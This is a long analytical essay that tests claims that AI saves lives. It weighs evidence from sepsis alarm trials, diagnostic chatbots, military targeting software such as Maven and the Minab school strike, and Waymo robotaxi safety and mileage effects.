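The largest sepsis trial, SCREEN, tested an alert based on a simple rule, with no machine learning. Its 45 wards at five hospitals began showing the alert to staff in a random order, five wards every two months. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* explains that the software recorded alerts but hid them until a ward's turn came. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 60,055 patients. After an alert, staff who could see it were 30% more likely to test lactate and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluid.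 Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower (95% interval 7% to 23%). Resuscitation calls, new dialysis and *Clostridium difficile* infections all increased.

The same rule ran on every ward, but it triggered alerts for 17.6% of patients while the alerts were hidden and 14.6% once staff could see them. Showing an alert can't prevent the deterioration that first triggers it, so either staff had become more watchful in general or the later patients were less ill to begin with. Some wards had also switched to COVID-19 patients during the trial. The statistical adjustment has to remove any such difference, and readers can't tell how well it did so.

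A commentary on the Sensible Medicine site, *sepsis screening decreases mortality*, criticizes the paper for stressing the relative reduction without ever discussing the much less impressive absolute one. It also objects that the conclusion leaves out the words "in hospital". The omission matters because patients who go home or to a hospice to die don't count as hospital deaths.

The largest effect came from an alarm called CONCERN. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, tested it at two American health systems. The alarm uses nurses' notes and the pattern in which they make them to show the whole team a green, yellow or red rating. Epic's first model looked good partly because it had picked up what clinicians already suspected, whereas CONCERN is designed to use nurses' suspicions. A nurse may be worried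 for hours before a doctor hears about it, so a flag can be useful even when someone on the staff already knows.

NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a trial covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in the units with the alarm and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Liu, summarising the trial for doctors, concludes that the alarm "works, and saves lives", and gives a 35.6% lower risk of death at any given moment.

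That may be right, but a third of all deaths is a lot for an alarm to prevent. In the largest review that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, doctors judged only 3.6% of hospital deaths avoidable. An alarm might also save people whose care contained no error, but the true effect is probably smaller than 36%. Because the researchers randomised units rather than patients, a few units with unusually sick patients could also have shifted the result.

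| Study | How patients came to have the alarm | Deaths with the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | hospital by hospital, mostly not at random | 16% lower |
| COMPOSER | before and after | 17% lower than forecast, 8% lower than before |
| Electrocardiogram, risk of death | randomised patients | 16% lower |
| Electrocardiogram, weak heart | randomised patients | no difference |
| SCREEN | wards in random order | 15% lower |
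| CONCERN | randomised units | 36% lower |

The benefit is not clearly smaller in randomised trials, but their results vary more, and two smaller trials were among the disappointing ones. Escobar and colleagues describe a careful trial by Kollef and others in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths. In a Thai trial, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from about 60% to 68%. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers that trial alongside TREWS and COMPOSER and counts two of the three as improving patients' outcomes. The TREWS and COMPOSER studies both reported fewer deaths, so the randomised Thai trial appears to be the one without a significant benefit.

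### Whether AI beats a simple score

SCREEN's simple rule reduced deaths by about as much as Kaiser's hourly updated statistical model. The hospitals and patients were too different for a fair comparison, but the result raises a question about Kaiser's baseline, which was no automatic alert. A hospital that already adds up a score from pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate would gain less by switching to AI than Kaiser reported.

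AI predicts better than simple scores. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review of six studies in which statistical and machine-learning models ranked patients correctly 80% of the time, compared with 73% for simple scores. The models needed 4.9 alerts to find one true case, while the simple scores needed 7.1. That is about 30% fewer patients to check for each one found, which is useful on a busy ward. None of the trials described here compared deaths under AI with deaths under a simple score, so we don't know how many lives were saved by the AI itself rather than by having some alarm and a team to answer it.

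The response to an alert may matter more than the prediction. Escobar and colleagues cite a hospital where an automated version of a standard score made no difference to deaths. Nurses found the alerts excessive and largely ignored them. A better algorithm would have produced fewer false alarms, but Kaiser's remote nurses might also have reduced them using the old score. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of many kinds of sepsis alert and found 19% fewer deaths, about the same reduction as for the AI systems in the table.

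### Diagnosis and chatbots

For systems that suggest a diagnosis, the evidence that they would save lives is even weaker, because most tests of them involve no patients. Microsoft, for example, tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO on simulated cases, in which the software asked questions and ordered medical tests. Such a trial measures accuracy, but it doesn't show how many real patients get a wrong diagnosis, how many of their doctors would follow the software's advice, or how many of those patients have an illness that treatment can cure.

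Even an accurate system may add little when a doctor makes the final decision. The internal medicine review describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through standard written cases, some with help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it. Today's models are much stronger, but a doctor still has to recognise when the model is right.

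With consumer chatbots, the patient is the one who has to act. Someone with chest pain describes it, the chatbot advises going to hospital or waiting, and the person decides. A chatbot can save people who would otherwise have stayed at home, but it can also cause deaths by reassuring people who would otherwise have gone to hospital.

Whether a medical chatbot sends more people to hospital than it keeps at home depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose 1,000 people with real emergencies consult a chatbot that recognises 90% of emergencies, and all of them follow its advice. If 700 would have gone to hospital anyway, the chatbot sends 270 of the other 300 and wrongly keeps 70 of the 700 at home, a gain of 200. If 950 would have gone anyway, it sends 45 more people and keeps 95 at home, a loss of 50. It breaks even when 90% would have gone anyway, so a chatbot must be much more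 accurate to help with a symptom that already sends nearly everyone to an emergency department than with one that most people ignore.

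## Military claims that autonomy spares civilians

Hospital alarms have been tested in randomised trials, but armies do not run such trials in combat. People who claim that autonomy would spare civilians therefore argue from the ways soldiers fail and from reviews of past incidents. The claim covers both autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, and targeting software, which finds or recommends targets but leaves the decision to people. Most of the argument is about autonomous weapons, but the most disputed recent case, in the 2026 war with Iran, is about targeting software.

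### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known version of the argument, including in a chapter for a 2017 United Nations collection on autonomous weapons. He argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than people do, though he does not expect them to be perfect. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a wish to avenge their friends, and under stress they tend to see what they expect to see. A robot has none of these motives and no need to protect itself, so where a frightened soldier would shoot first, it could hold fire until a person was clearly a combatant.

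He has in mind errors like the one in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 passengers. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel on a ship within range of enemy aircraft.

The self-protection argument is strong for a robot on its own but weaker for one that guards people, because waiting puts them at risk. Drone crews offer a partial test, since they already fight without physical danger. Larry Lewis, who spent years reviewing civilian casualties for the US military, describes one case in a report for the research organisation CNA (2018). In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the video told the crew that children were present. The crew did not pass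 this on to American troops on the ground, and described the vehicles to them in more threatening terms than the analysts had used. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties.

Arkin could reply that the crew feared for the troops, and that software can operate without that fear. But someone has to decide how much evidence the software requires before it treats a vehicle as hostile, and a commander who expects an attack may set that threshold low.

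The American government made a broader case in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It claimed five benefits:

| Claimed benefit | One of the paper's examples |
|---|---|
| Weapons that make themselves harmless | anti-aircraft rounds that self-destruct instead of falling to the ground |
| Better awareness of civilians | AI that searches hours of surveillance video |
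| Better forecasts of a strike's effects | software that estimates civilian harm in minutes instead of hours or days |
| More accurate attacks | guided bombs with smaller warheads |
| Less need to fire at once in self-defence | microphones that locate gunfire in under a second |

The paper compares these benefits with the lives that driverless cars and medical AI might save, and urges governments to encourage the technology instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. American delegates repeated the five points in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020).

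The paper has no figures for civilian casualties. One of its examples is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Dropping fewer bombs on a bridge very probably kills fewer people who live near it. But a person chose that target, and there was no doubt that it was a bridge. Better guidance helps a weapon hit what the attacker has chosen, but it doesn't protect civilians whom the attacker has targeted by mistake.

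### How Lewis sorted the incidents

Lewis found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) explains how he reached such findings.

The method came from research on friendly fire. Analysts reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, operational records and press accounts, then looked for recurring causes. CNA has examined about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and the Saudi-led campaign in Yemen.

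The main division depends on what the attackers believed. If they took civilians for the enemy, the incident is a misidentification. If they aimed at a real military target and also hit civilians, it is collateral damage. Lewis and Ilachinski then divide each group by what went wrong:

| | What went wrong | Software that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Civilians looked or behaved like a threat | a record of normal civilian activity in the area |
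| Misidentification | The attackers lost track of the real target and followed someone else | an alert that the vehicle on screen is no longer the same one |
| Collateral damage | Nobody noticed civilians in a building, or they arrived after the last check | a comparison of old and new images |
| Collateral damage | Civilians walked or drove into the area at the last moment | an alert when new people appear near the target |
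| Collateral damage | The weapon missed, damaged the building next door or set off a second explosion | better modelling of the weapon's effects |

They also suggest software that recognises protective symbols such as the red cross, which Australian forces have tried in field experiments.

The sorting had practical value. Between 2006 and 2008, American and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties on the assumption that nearly all of them were collateral damage. The number of incidents kept rising because precautions for people near a target do not protect civilians who are themselves targeted.

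Lewis infers less from all this than Arkin or the American government does. He claims that people fail in recurring ways and that software could warn them at those points, but he doesn't conclude that machines should decide whom to attack. He and Ilachinski add that they have not seen militaries buy equipment to spare civilians.

### Soldiers at their worst, or a well-run operation

Arkin compares the robot with a soldier who is frightened or angry, but the incidents in Lewis's reports mostly look different. In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw four people on a nearby ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks, one with what looked like a weapon slung over the back. Attackers had hit the soldiers' post every day for a week. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four. They were between 6 and 17 years old and had been cutting grass with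 sickles. Nobody acted from revenge, so removing that motive would not have helped, though a robot that could take the risk of waiting might have changed the outcome.

The average unit is a fairer baseline for an autonomous system, and a unit with good procedures is a harder one to beat. From 2009, allied forces in Afghanistan began to make more decisions ahead of combat. They studied normal life in an area before operating there, and placed snipers early so that troops would have less need to call in air strikes. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. Harm per operation also fell where they could measure it, so the drop did not come only from fewer operations. Lewis found that the changes did not appear to make the missions less effective or the troops less safe.

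Suppose a force causes 100 civilian casualties a year, 50 of them through misidentification, and new software would prevent 30% of those 50, or 15 casualties. If better procedures had already prevented 20 of the 50, the same software would prevent 30% of the remaining 30, or 9. Using the force without those procedures as the baseline therefore credits the software with improvements that an army could make without it.

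### Incidents that never reach the files

Lewis could sort only incidents that somebody had noticed. In Kunar, the district police reported the casualties within about an hour. In another of his cases, a sniper shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. Afghan police with the snipers recognised him as a local farmer. Without the police, both attacks might have been recorded as successful strikes on combatants.

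Misidentification may account for more than half of civilian casualties, especially in air campaigns where no troops or friendly police visit the site. It also makes military records risky material for training software. If some of the "combatants" in old strike videos were farmers, a system trained on those videos will learn to treat farmers as combatants.

The files also leave out occasions when people held fire, and this omission matters more for a claim that autonomy would have saved lives. In one case, an attack helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road used by military convoys and thought they were planting a bomb. The crew didn't have to attack at once, so they moved to another angle, saw that the figures were children, and left. A review of deaths would omit this case because nobody died, even though a machine that fired on the children would have added two deaths.

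Troops in Afghanistan once stopped firing warning shots because a few of the shots had harmed civilians. Analysis later showed that civilian harm had gone up overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn approaching drivers. The troops had considered only recorded deaths, which included those that warning shots caused but not those they prevented.

### Better information, or the same mistakes faster

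Even for the incidents on record, a machine could do better only if it had better information or made better use of what was there. Lewis's cases differ a good deal in this respect:

| Incident | What should have stopped the attack | Would software have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Kunar, 2011 | The "weapon" was a sickle and the "men" were girls | Only from the same view across a valley |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Analysts had reported children | Yes, if it received their messages |
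| Kabul, 2021 | The car had stopped at an aid organisation's office | Yes, if somebody had recorded what the office was |
| Iraq, 2003 | An early-warning plane had reported the aircraft as friendly | The information was available, but the system did not connect it to its own track |

The Kabul case is this literature's closest parallel to Waymo's replays of fatal crashes. On 29 August 2021, an American drone hit a car that commanders believed belonged to a suicide bomber. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that AI could have warned of people entering the courtyard, paused the attack, or flagged the driver's visit to a humanitarian office that day.

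These suggestions are reasonable, but nobody ran any software on the video. The people who wrote them also knew how the strike had ended. Software would have had the same poor video as the people involved in the strike, and the US Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed to the mistake (Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*).

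In the 2003 case, a Patriot air-defence system in Iraq misidentified an American Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the system to its operating mode without checking the track, and a few seconds later it fired automatically, killing the pilot. Lewis blames both the people and the way they worked with the system.

Published accuracy figures for targeting software are scarce and not encouraging. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports Pentagon data showing that the Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The data first appeared in 2024, so they may not reflect the system that American forces used in 2026. They also cover objects in general, and do not measure how well Maven distinguishes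 fighters from civilians or how well analysts perform with its help.

High accuracy would not show that a system spares civilians either, because civilians usually far outnumber fighters. Lewis and Ilachinski cite Chinese software that reportedly identifies American aircraft on runways with 92% accuracy. Suppose the software sorted vehicles in a city equally well, and 10 of every 1,000 vehicles were military. It would flag about 9 military vehicles and 79 civilian ones, so about nine in ten of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. A person reviewing the flagged vehicles could remove most of the civilian ones, given enough time.

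### Objections from law and ethics

Human Rights Watch (2016) objects that autonomous weapons could not reliably meet two requirements of the laws of war, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants. Proportionality requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, and the balance can change during an attack. The group quotes one of its critics, who thinks machines could estimate the likely harm to civilians but doubts they will soon be able to assess military advantage robustly.

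That doubt is about ten years old, and AI has improved greatly since. Proportionality remains hard for a different reason. Engineers can check an estimate of civilian harm against what happened, but they can't measure how many civilian deaths a given military advantage would justify.

Lewis answers that human judgement doesn't reliably protect civilians either. In UN discussions, one observer worried that a machine would fail to notice that an apparent attacker was mentally ill. Lewis points out that soldiers in Afghanistan several times killed people who seemed to pose a threat, and learned only afterwards that those people were mentally ill or impaired. He proposes using autonomous systems first in settings such as underwater or in air defence, where civilians are rare or easy to recognise.

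This would be safer, but it weakens the humanitarian argument because there are few civilian lives to save in areas with few civilians. The largest reductions in civilian deaths would have to come in crowded towns where fighters don't wear uniforms, which is where Lewis himself expects machines to have the most difficulty.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar distinction on technical grounds, between attacks on known, fixed targets and attacks on something uncertain that has just appeared. It argues that autonomous weapons can't yet handle uncertain targets. Its example of a known target shows that these attacks can go wrong too. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for the building they meant to destroy. An autonomous bomb given the same coordinates would also have hit the embassy.

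In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross says that people must keep control over weapons and the use of force. Lewis agrees that human judgement is essential but thinks the debate focuses too much on the moment of firing. In the Patriot case, planners could have set up safe return routes for aircraft, and the battery could have checked with higher command before it fired. More human control at those points might have saved the pilot, whether a person or the system launched the missile.

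Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if they killed fewer civilians. Human Rights Watch reported that 26 states supported a ban by July 2018, and that many governments and religious leaders opposed the weapons for moral reasons. These opponents often appeal to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that invokes humanity and the public conscience. If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, it is still wrong when fewer civilians die. This moral objection is not evidence that autonomous weapons would kill more civilians.

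### Drones and disputed counts

Supporters of drones, which are not autonomous because people fly them remotely, have already made a similar promise. Commentators called drone strikes "surgical" and even the most humane form of warfare ever. They reasoned, sensibly, that a drone can watch a target for hours and carries fairly small weapons.

Lewis compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan and found that drones had ten times the rate of civilian-casualty incidents. He attributes the difference to how forces used the drones. Information passed through a complicated chain of command and often failed to reach the people who needed it, as in Uruzgan. Good cameras and precise weapons had also made commanders less careful about procedures.

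Lewis notes that the figure applies only to that period and those operations. It also counts incidents, not deaths. If each drone incident killed one civilian and each crewed-aircraft incident killed ten, drones and crewed aircraft would kill the same number of civilians per strike. His 2018 report gives the ratio without the numbers behind it, so readers can't tell how much chance contributed or whether drones had the harder missions. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer low civilian harm from a weapon's specifications.

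Civilian deaths are also hard to count. Official and independent counts of civilian deaths from American drone strikes have differed several-fold. Governments rely on their own intelligence about who the dead were, while outside groups rely on witnesses and local reports. Counts can differ even when few people die. In early 2024, American forces struck targets in Iraq that they had identified with Maven's help. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, says that local people reported up to three civilian deaths and that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

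When official and independent counts of civilian deaths differ several-fold, comparing one with the other can make a new system appear to save lives when it doesn't. Suppose officials count 20 civilian deaths in 1,000 strikes and independent monitors count 80. Comparing the new system's official count with the old system's independent count would show 75% fewer deaths, even if nothing had changed. Using official counts for both is better, but it works only if officials miss the same share of deaths each time. In a faster campaign, investigators have less time for each strike, so recorded deaths per strike could fall because investigators miss more of them.

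### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Maven, made by Palantir, combines radar, satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should attack a target and with what weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Planning that once took hours or days can now take minutes.

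On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The building had once been part of a naval base. According to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015, it had its own entrances by early 2016, and its play area was visible on Google Earth.

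Press accounts of the cause have changed. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise cited sources who blamed people, and explained that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite images with new ones. The Decoder, drawing on other outlets' reporting, said the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

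In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had reached a more mixed conclusion. According to a summary on the French website Developpez.com, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven had all contributed. The summary's headline goes further and describes Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

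The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its inquiry into the Iran school strike. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing for publication. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by 26 November.

The accounts are compatible. Old intelligence could have put the school on a list, software could have passed it along, and people in a hurry could have approved it. But the accounts don't establish whether the school would have been attacked without Maven. Planners without it might have attacked the building too, only later, if the target database described it as part of a naval base. But if slower planning would have given someone time to look at a recent image, the children died because of Maven's speed. Only the inquiry's evidence about who checked what, and how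 quickly, could help decide between these possibilities.

Minab has also led to a claim that more AI would have saved lives. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for software that would automatically compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. Such a check would probably have flagged this school. The workload also looks manageable. If the software flagged a tenth of the first day's 1,000 targets, and each took an analyst half an hour, the reviews would take 50 hours, or about seven analysts on one shift.

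But a flag saves lives only if someone acts on it, as hospitals have found, and the military had already missed one note about the school. More checking also fits badly with a campaign judged by how many targets it hits. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who warns that operators have very little time to review each target. Such speed also makes more strikes possible, which could harm more civilians overall even if each strike carries less risk.

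### What published data would have to show

To test whether targeting software spares civilians, an independent analyst would need the number of strikes with and without it, the civilian deaths in each group, and enough detail to compare similar targets in similar places. The American working paper of 2018 provides none of this. That year, Lewis asked for such a comparison of autonomous and other weapons, and he cites no military that had published one. In November 2026 he told Newsweek that without assessing the effects of AI in operations, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse".

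Militaries carry out enough strikes to test whether autonomy spares civilians, whereas the rarity of deaths in robotaxis makes similar claims about them hard to test. If 2% of strikes harm civilians and software halves this to 1%, comparing about 2,300 strikes with the software and 2,300 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. American and Israeli forces hit nearly three times that many targets in the first month of the Iran war.

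Militaries can also collect the data when they want to. In Afghanistan, CNA tracked the share of operations that harmed civilians each month. When the figures worsened in January 2011, CNA alerted the headquarters, which changed its operations, and the rates fell again. In the Iran war, sources told KEYT that by early July nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review of the Minab strike, the most notorious of the war. Such a review almost always follows a noteworthy strike immediately. If the Pentagon has treated less prominent strikes the same way, it may not know how many civilians died in them, whether or not they involved Maven.

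## Risk that moves to other people and places

Software that halves the civilian deaths from each strike will still increase civilian deaths if an army uses it to carry out three times as many strikes. Total harm depends on exposure as well as on the rate of harm, and it includes everyone the system affects:

total harm = the sum, over all groups of people, of rate of harm × exposure

Most lives-saved claims report one rate for one kind of activity. The net effect also depends on whether the system changes how much of that activity happens and whether it raises the risk for people outside the comparison.

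### How many human miles a driverless mile must replace

Let b be the human rate of injury crashes per mile, r the relative risk of a driverless car, and s the number of human-driven miles that each driverless mile replaces. A driverless mile adds rb crashes and removes sb, so

change in crashes per driverless mile = b(r − s)

Autonomous driving reduces total crashes only if the number of human-driven miles that each autonomous mile replaces is greater than the system's crash risk per mile relative to human drivers. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, a relative risk of 0.18, so each Waymo mile must replace more than 0.18 human-driven miles to reduce injury crashes.

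Waymo's threshold of an 80% rise in overall travel is too low if driverless cars replace all human driving. Travel could then grow by more than 450% (1/0.18 − 1) before crashes returned to their old level.

For a small fleet, an 80% rise in total travel is much too high a threshold. Suppose people drive 100 million miles a year in a city and a new fleet drives 1 million. The number of crashes stays the same if the fleet replaces 180,000 human miles, which raises total travel by only 0.82%. The 80% threshold works as a share of the fleet's own mileage, because crashes increase if more than about 82% of its miles are additional travel.

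### What robotaxi miles replace

Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, used the company's reports to California's regulator, which cover 86 million miles from August 2023 to December 2025. About 54% of those miles had a passenger on board. The share was 36% in the first month and has stayed at 55% to 57% since mid-2025. Uber and Lyft drivers also cover many miles without a passenger. One estimate that Abdelhalim cites puts it at more than 40% of their total.

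The effect of those empty miles depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. The best available figures come from human-driven services. UC Davis reports that, of 7,333 ride-hailing trips surveyed in California in 2018 and 2019, about 47% replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, and another 5.8% would not otherwise have been made. The table applies several possibilities to Waymo's 271.3 million miles, assuming that the 54% share holds in every city.

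| What would have happened without Waymo | Human miles replaced per driverless mile | Effect on injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| A person drives every mile, as Waymo assumes | 1.00 | 841 fewer |
| Every passenger takes an Uber or Lyft that is empty for 40% of its miles | 0.89 | about 730 fewer |
| Every passenger drives directly there | 0.54 | about 370 fewer |
| 47% of passengers drive directly there; the rest add no human driving | 0.25 | about 80 fewer |
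| Nobody drives | 0 | about 180 more |

The fourth row uses the survey's proportions and treats all trips as equally long. It is probably too pessimistic, because some of those passengers would have taken a taxi, and taxis also drive empty miles. It also ignores the danger to people who would have walked or cycled. Still, even if Waymo's cars are as safe as the company reports, they could prevent less than a tenth of the crashes it claims.

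There is some evidence against the second row, although it would be the natural guess for a taxi service. YipitData, which analyses electronic receipts, followed 268 Uber customers who began using Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8% from the first half of the year, close to the 13.2% fall among Uber customers who never used Waymo. The Waymo users' total ride-hailing trips rose by 11%. So Waymo seems to have replaced few of their Uber rides, though they were unusually heavy users and the sample is small.

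Privately owned driverless cars could add more travel than robotaxis. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an experiment in which 43 households around Sacramento had a chauffeur for a week or two, to simulate owning a self-driving car. The households' mileage rose by 60%, and over half of the increase came from trips where the chauffeur was alone. People may run more errands with a free, temporary chauffeur than with a car they pay to run every day.

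If mileage did rise by 60%, cars as safe as Waymo's would still cut injury crashes by about 71%. Cars would need to be at least 37.5% safer than human drivers to avoid increasing crashes. In a milder example from Zipper, cars that are 20% safer and increase driving by 30% cause 4% more crashes. Extra travel is therefore a much bigger problem for the marginally safer cars in the argument against delay than for cars with Waymo's record.

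### Pedestrians, cyclists and the driver behind

Driverless cars could also protect their own passengers at the expense of other people on the road. The evidence from actual crashes is mostly reassuring. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than its human baseline, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Most people hurt in such crashes are outside the car, so these reductions protect people who never chose to use a robotaxi.

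The Insurance Institute's smaller study is less clear about cyclists. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes between driverless Waymos and cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high.

Rear-end crashes are the most obvious way for risk to move to other people, since a car that brakes sooner or more often gives the driver behind less time to react. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. The study gives no sign that Waymo has increased the risk to drivers behind, although they benefit less.

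Waymo's airbag figures show a similar difference. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself are 95% below the human baseline, while crashes that set one off in any vehicle are 82% below. Subtracting one set of rates from the other leaves crashes in which only someone else's airbag went off:

Waymo: 0.29 − 0.05 = 0.24 per million miles

human drivers: 1.61 − 1.06 = 0.55 per million miles

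That is a reduction of about 56%. The calculation is rough because the published rates are rounded, but it suggests that Waymo's cars also protect people in other vehicles, though much less than they protect their own passengers.

### Blocked ambulances and the San Francisco blackout

A stationary robotaxi can harm someone several streets away by delaying an ambulance, and crash rates would not include that harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights.

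Waymo (2026) explained to the state regulator that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. At about 5 p.m., the staff began to receive more requests than they could answer promptly, and some cars waited at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and Waymo says that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

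SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That confuses stops with cars, since only 829 cars were there.

The city described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, but warned that the blackout's own effects are hard to separate from those of the stranded cars.

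The failure was worse because a blackout also increases demand for emergency services. Dispatchers received about 40% more emergency calls than average that day. Human drivers also make mistakes in a blackout, but hundreds of them don't depend on one overloaded office for answers. Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

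The problem also occurs outside blackouts. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, including driving into active emergency scenes. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) covers a city supervisor's proposal to fine the companies responsible. Neither source gives a rate per mile or a comparison with human drivers, who also block ambulances.

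Officials have documented the delays, but nobody has measured their effect on deaths, and the city's filing does not link any death to them. Waymo's estimated benefit through June 2026 is only about four fatal crashes avoided, so four deaths from delayed ambulances over the same period would roughly cancel it.

### Side effects of hospital alerts

A hospital alarm takes staff time away from other patients. Epic's first sepsis model required 38 checks to find one patient with untreated sepsis. If each check took ten minutes, staff would spend more than six hours finding that patient.

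The workload can also grow suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same model's daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of those patients were sicker, so not all the extra alerts were false. The study counted alerts, so any harm to patients whose nurses were busy answering them is an inference.

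Alarms can also lead doctors to give antibiotics to people who don't need them. Tamma and colleagues (2017) followed 1,488 adults who received antibiotics in an American hospital and found that 20% had a harmful side effect. But doctors also overtreat without alarms. Klein Klouwenberg and colleagues (2015) reviewed 2,579 intensive care patients whom Dutch doctors had treated for sepsis. They judged that 13% had no infection and another 30% had only a possible one. A fair evaluation would therefore compare rates of overtreatment with and without the alarm.

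The SCREEN trial provides some of that comparison. Antibiotics can trigger *Clostridium difficile*, so the rise in those infections may be a side effect of the alerts. But the trial counted hospital deaths among all patients on the wards, whether or not they had an alert, so the result includes any deaths there from extra infections or distracted nurses. It doesn't include deaths elsewhere, such as any caused years later by antibiotic resistance. No trial of an alarm has been large or long enough to measure those deaths.

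Staff could harm patients by taking the absence of an alert to mean that a patient is fine. Epic's first sepsis model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis in Michigan. If 10% of them died, that would be about 171 deaths, and if false reassurance raised that number by 1%, nearly two more would die. The model's alerts would have saved only about one life there, so even slight false reassurance could outweigh the benefit.

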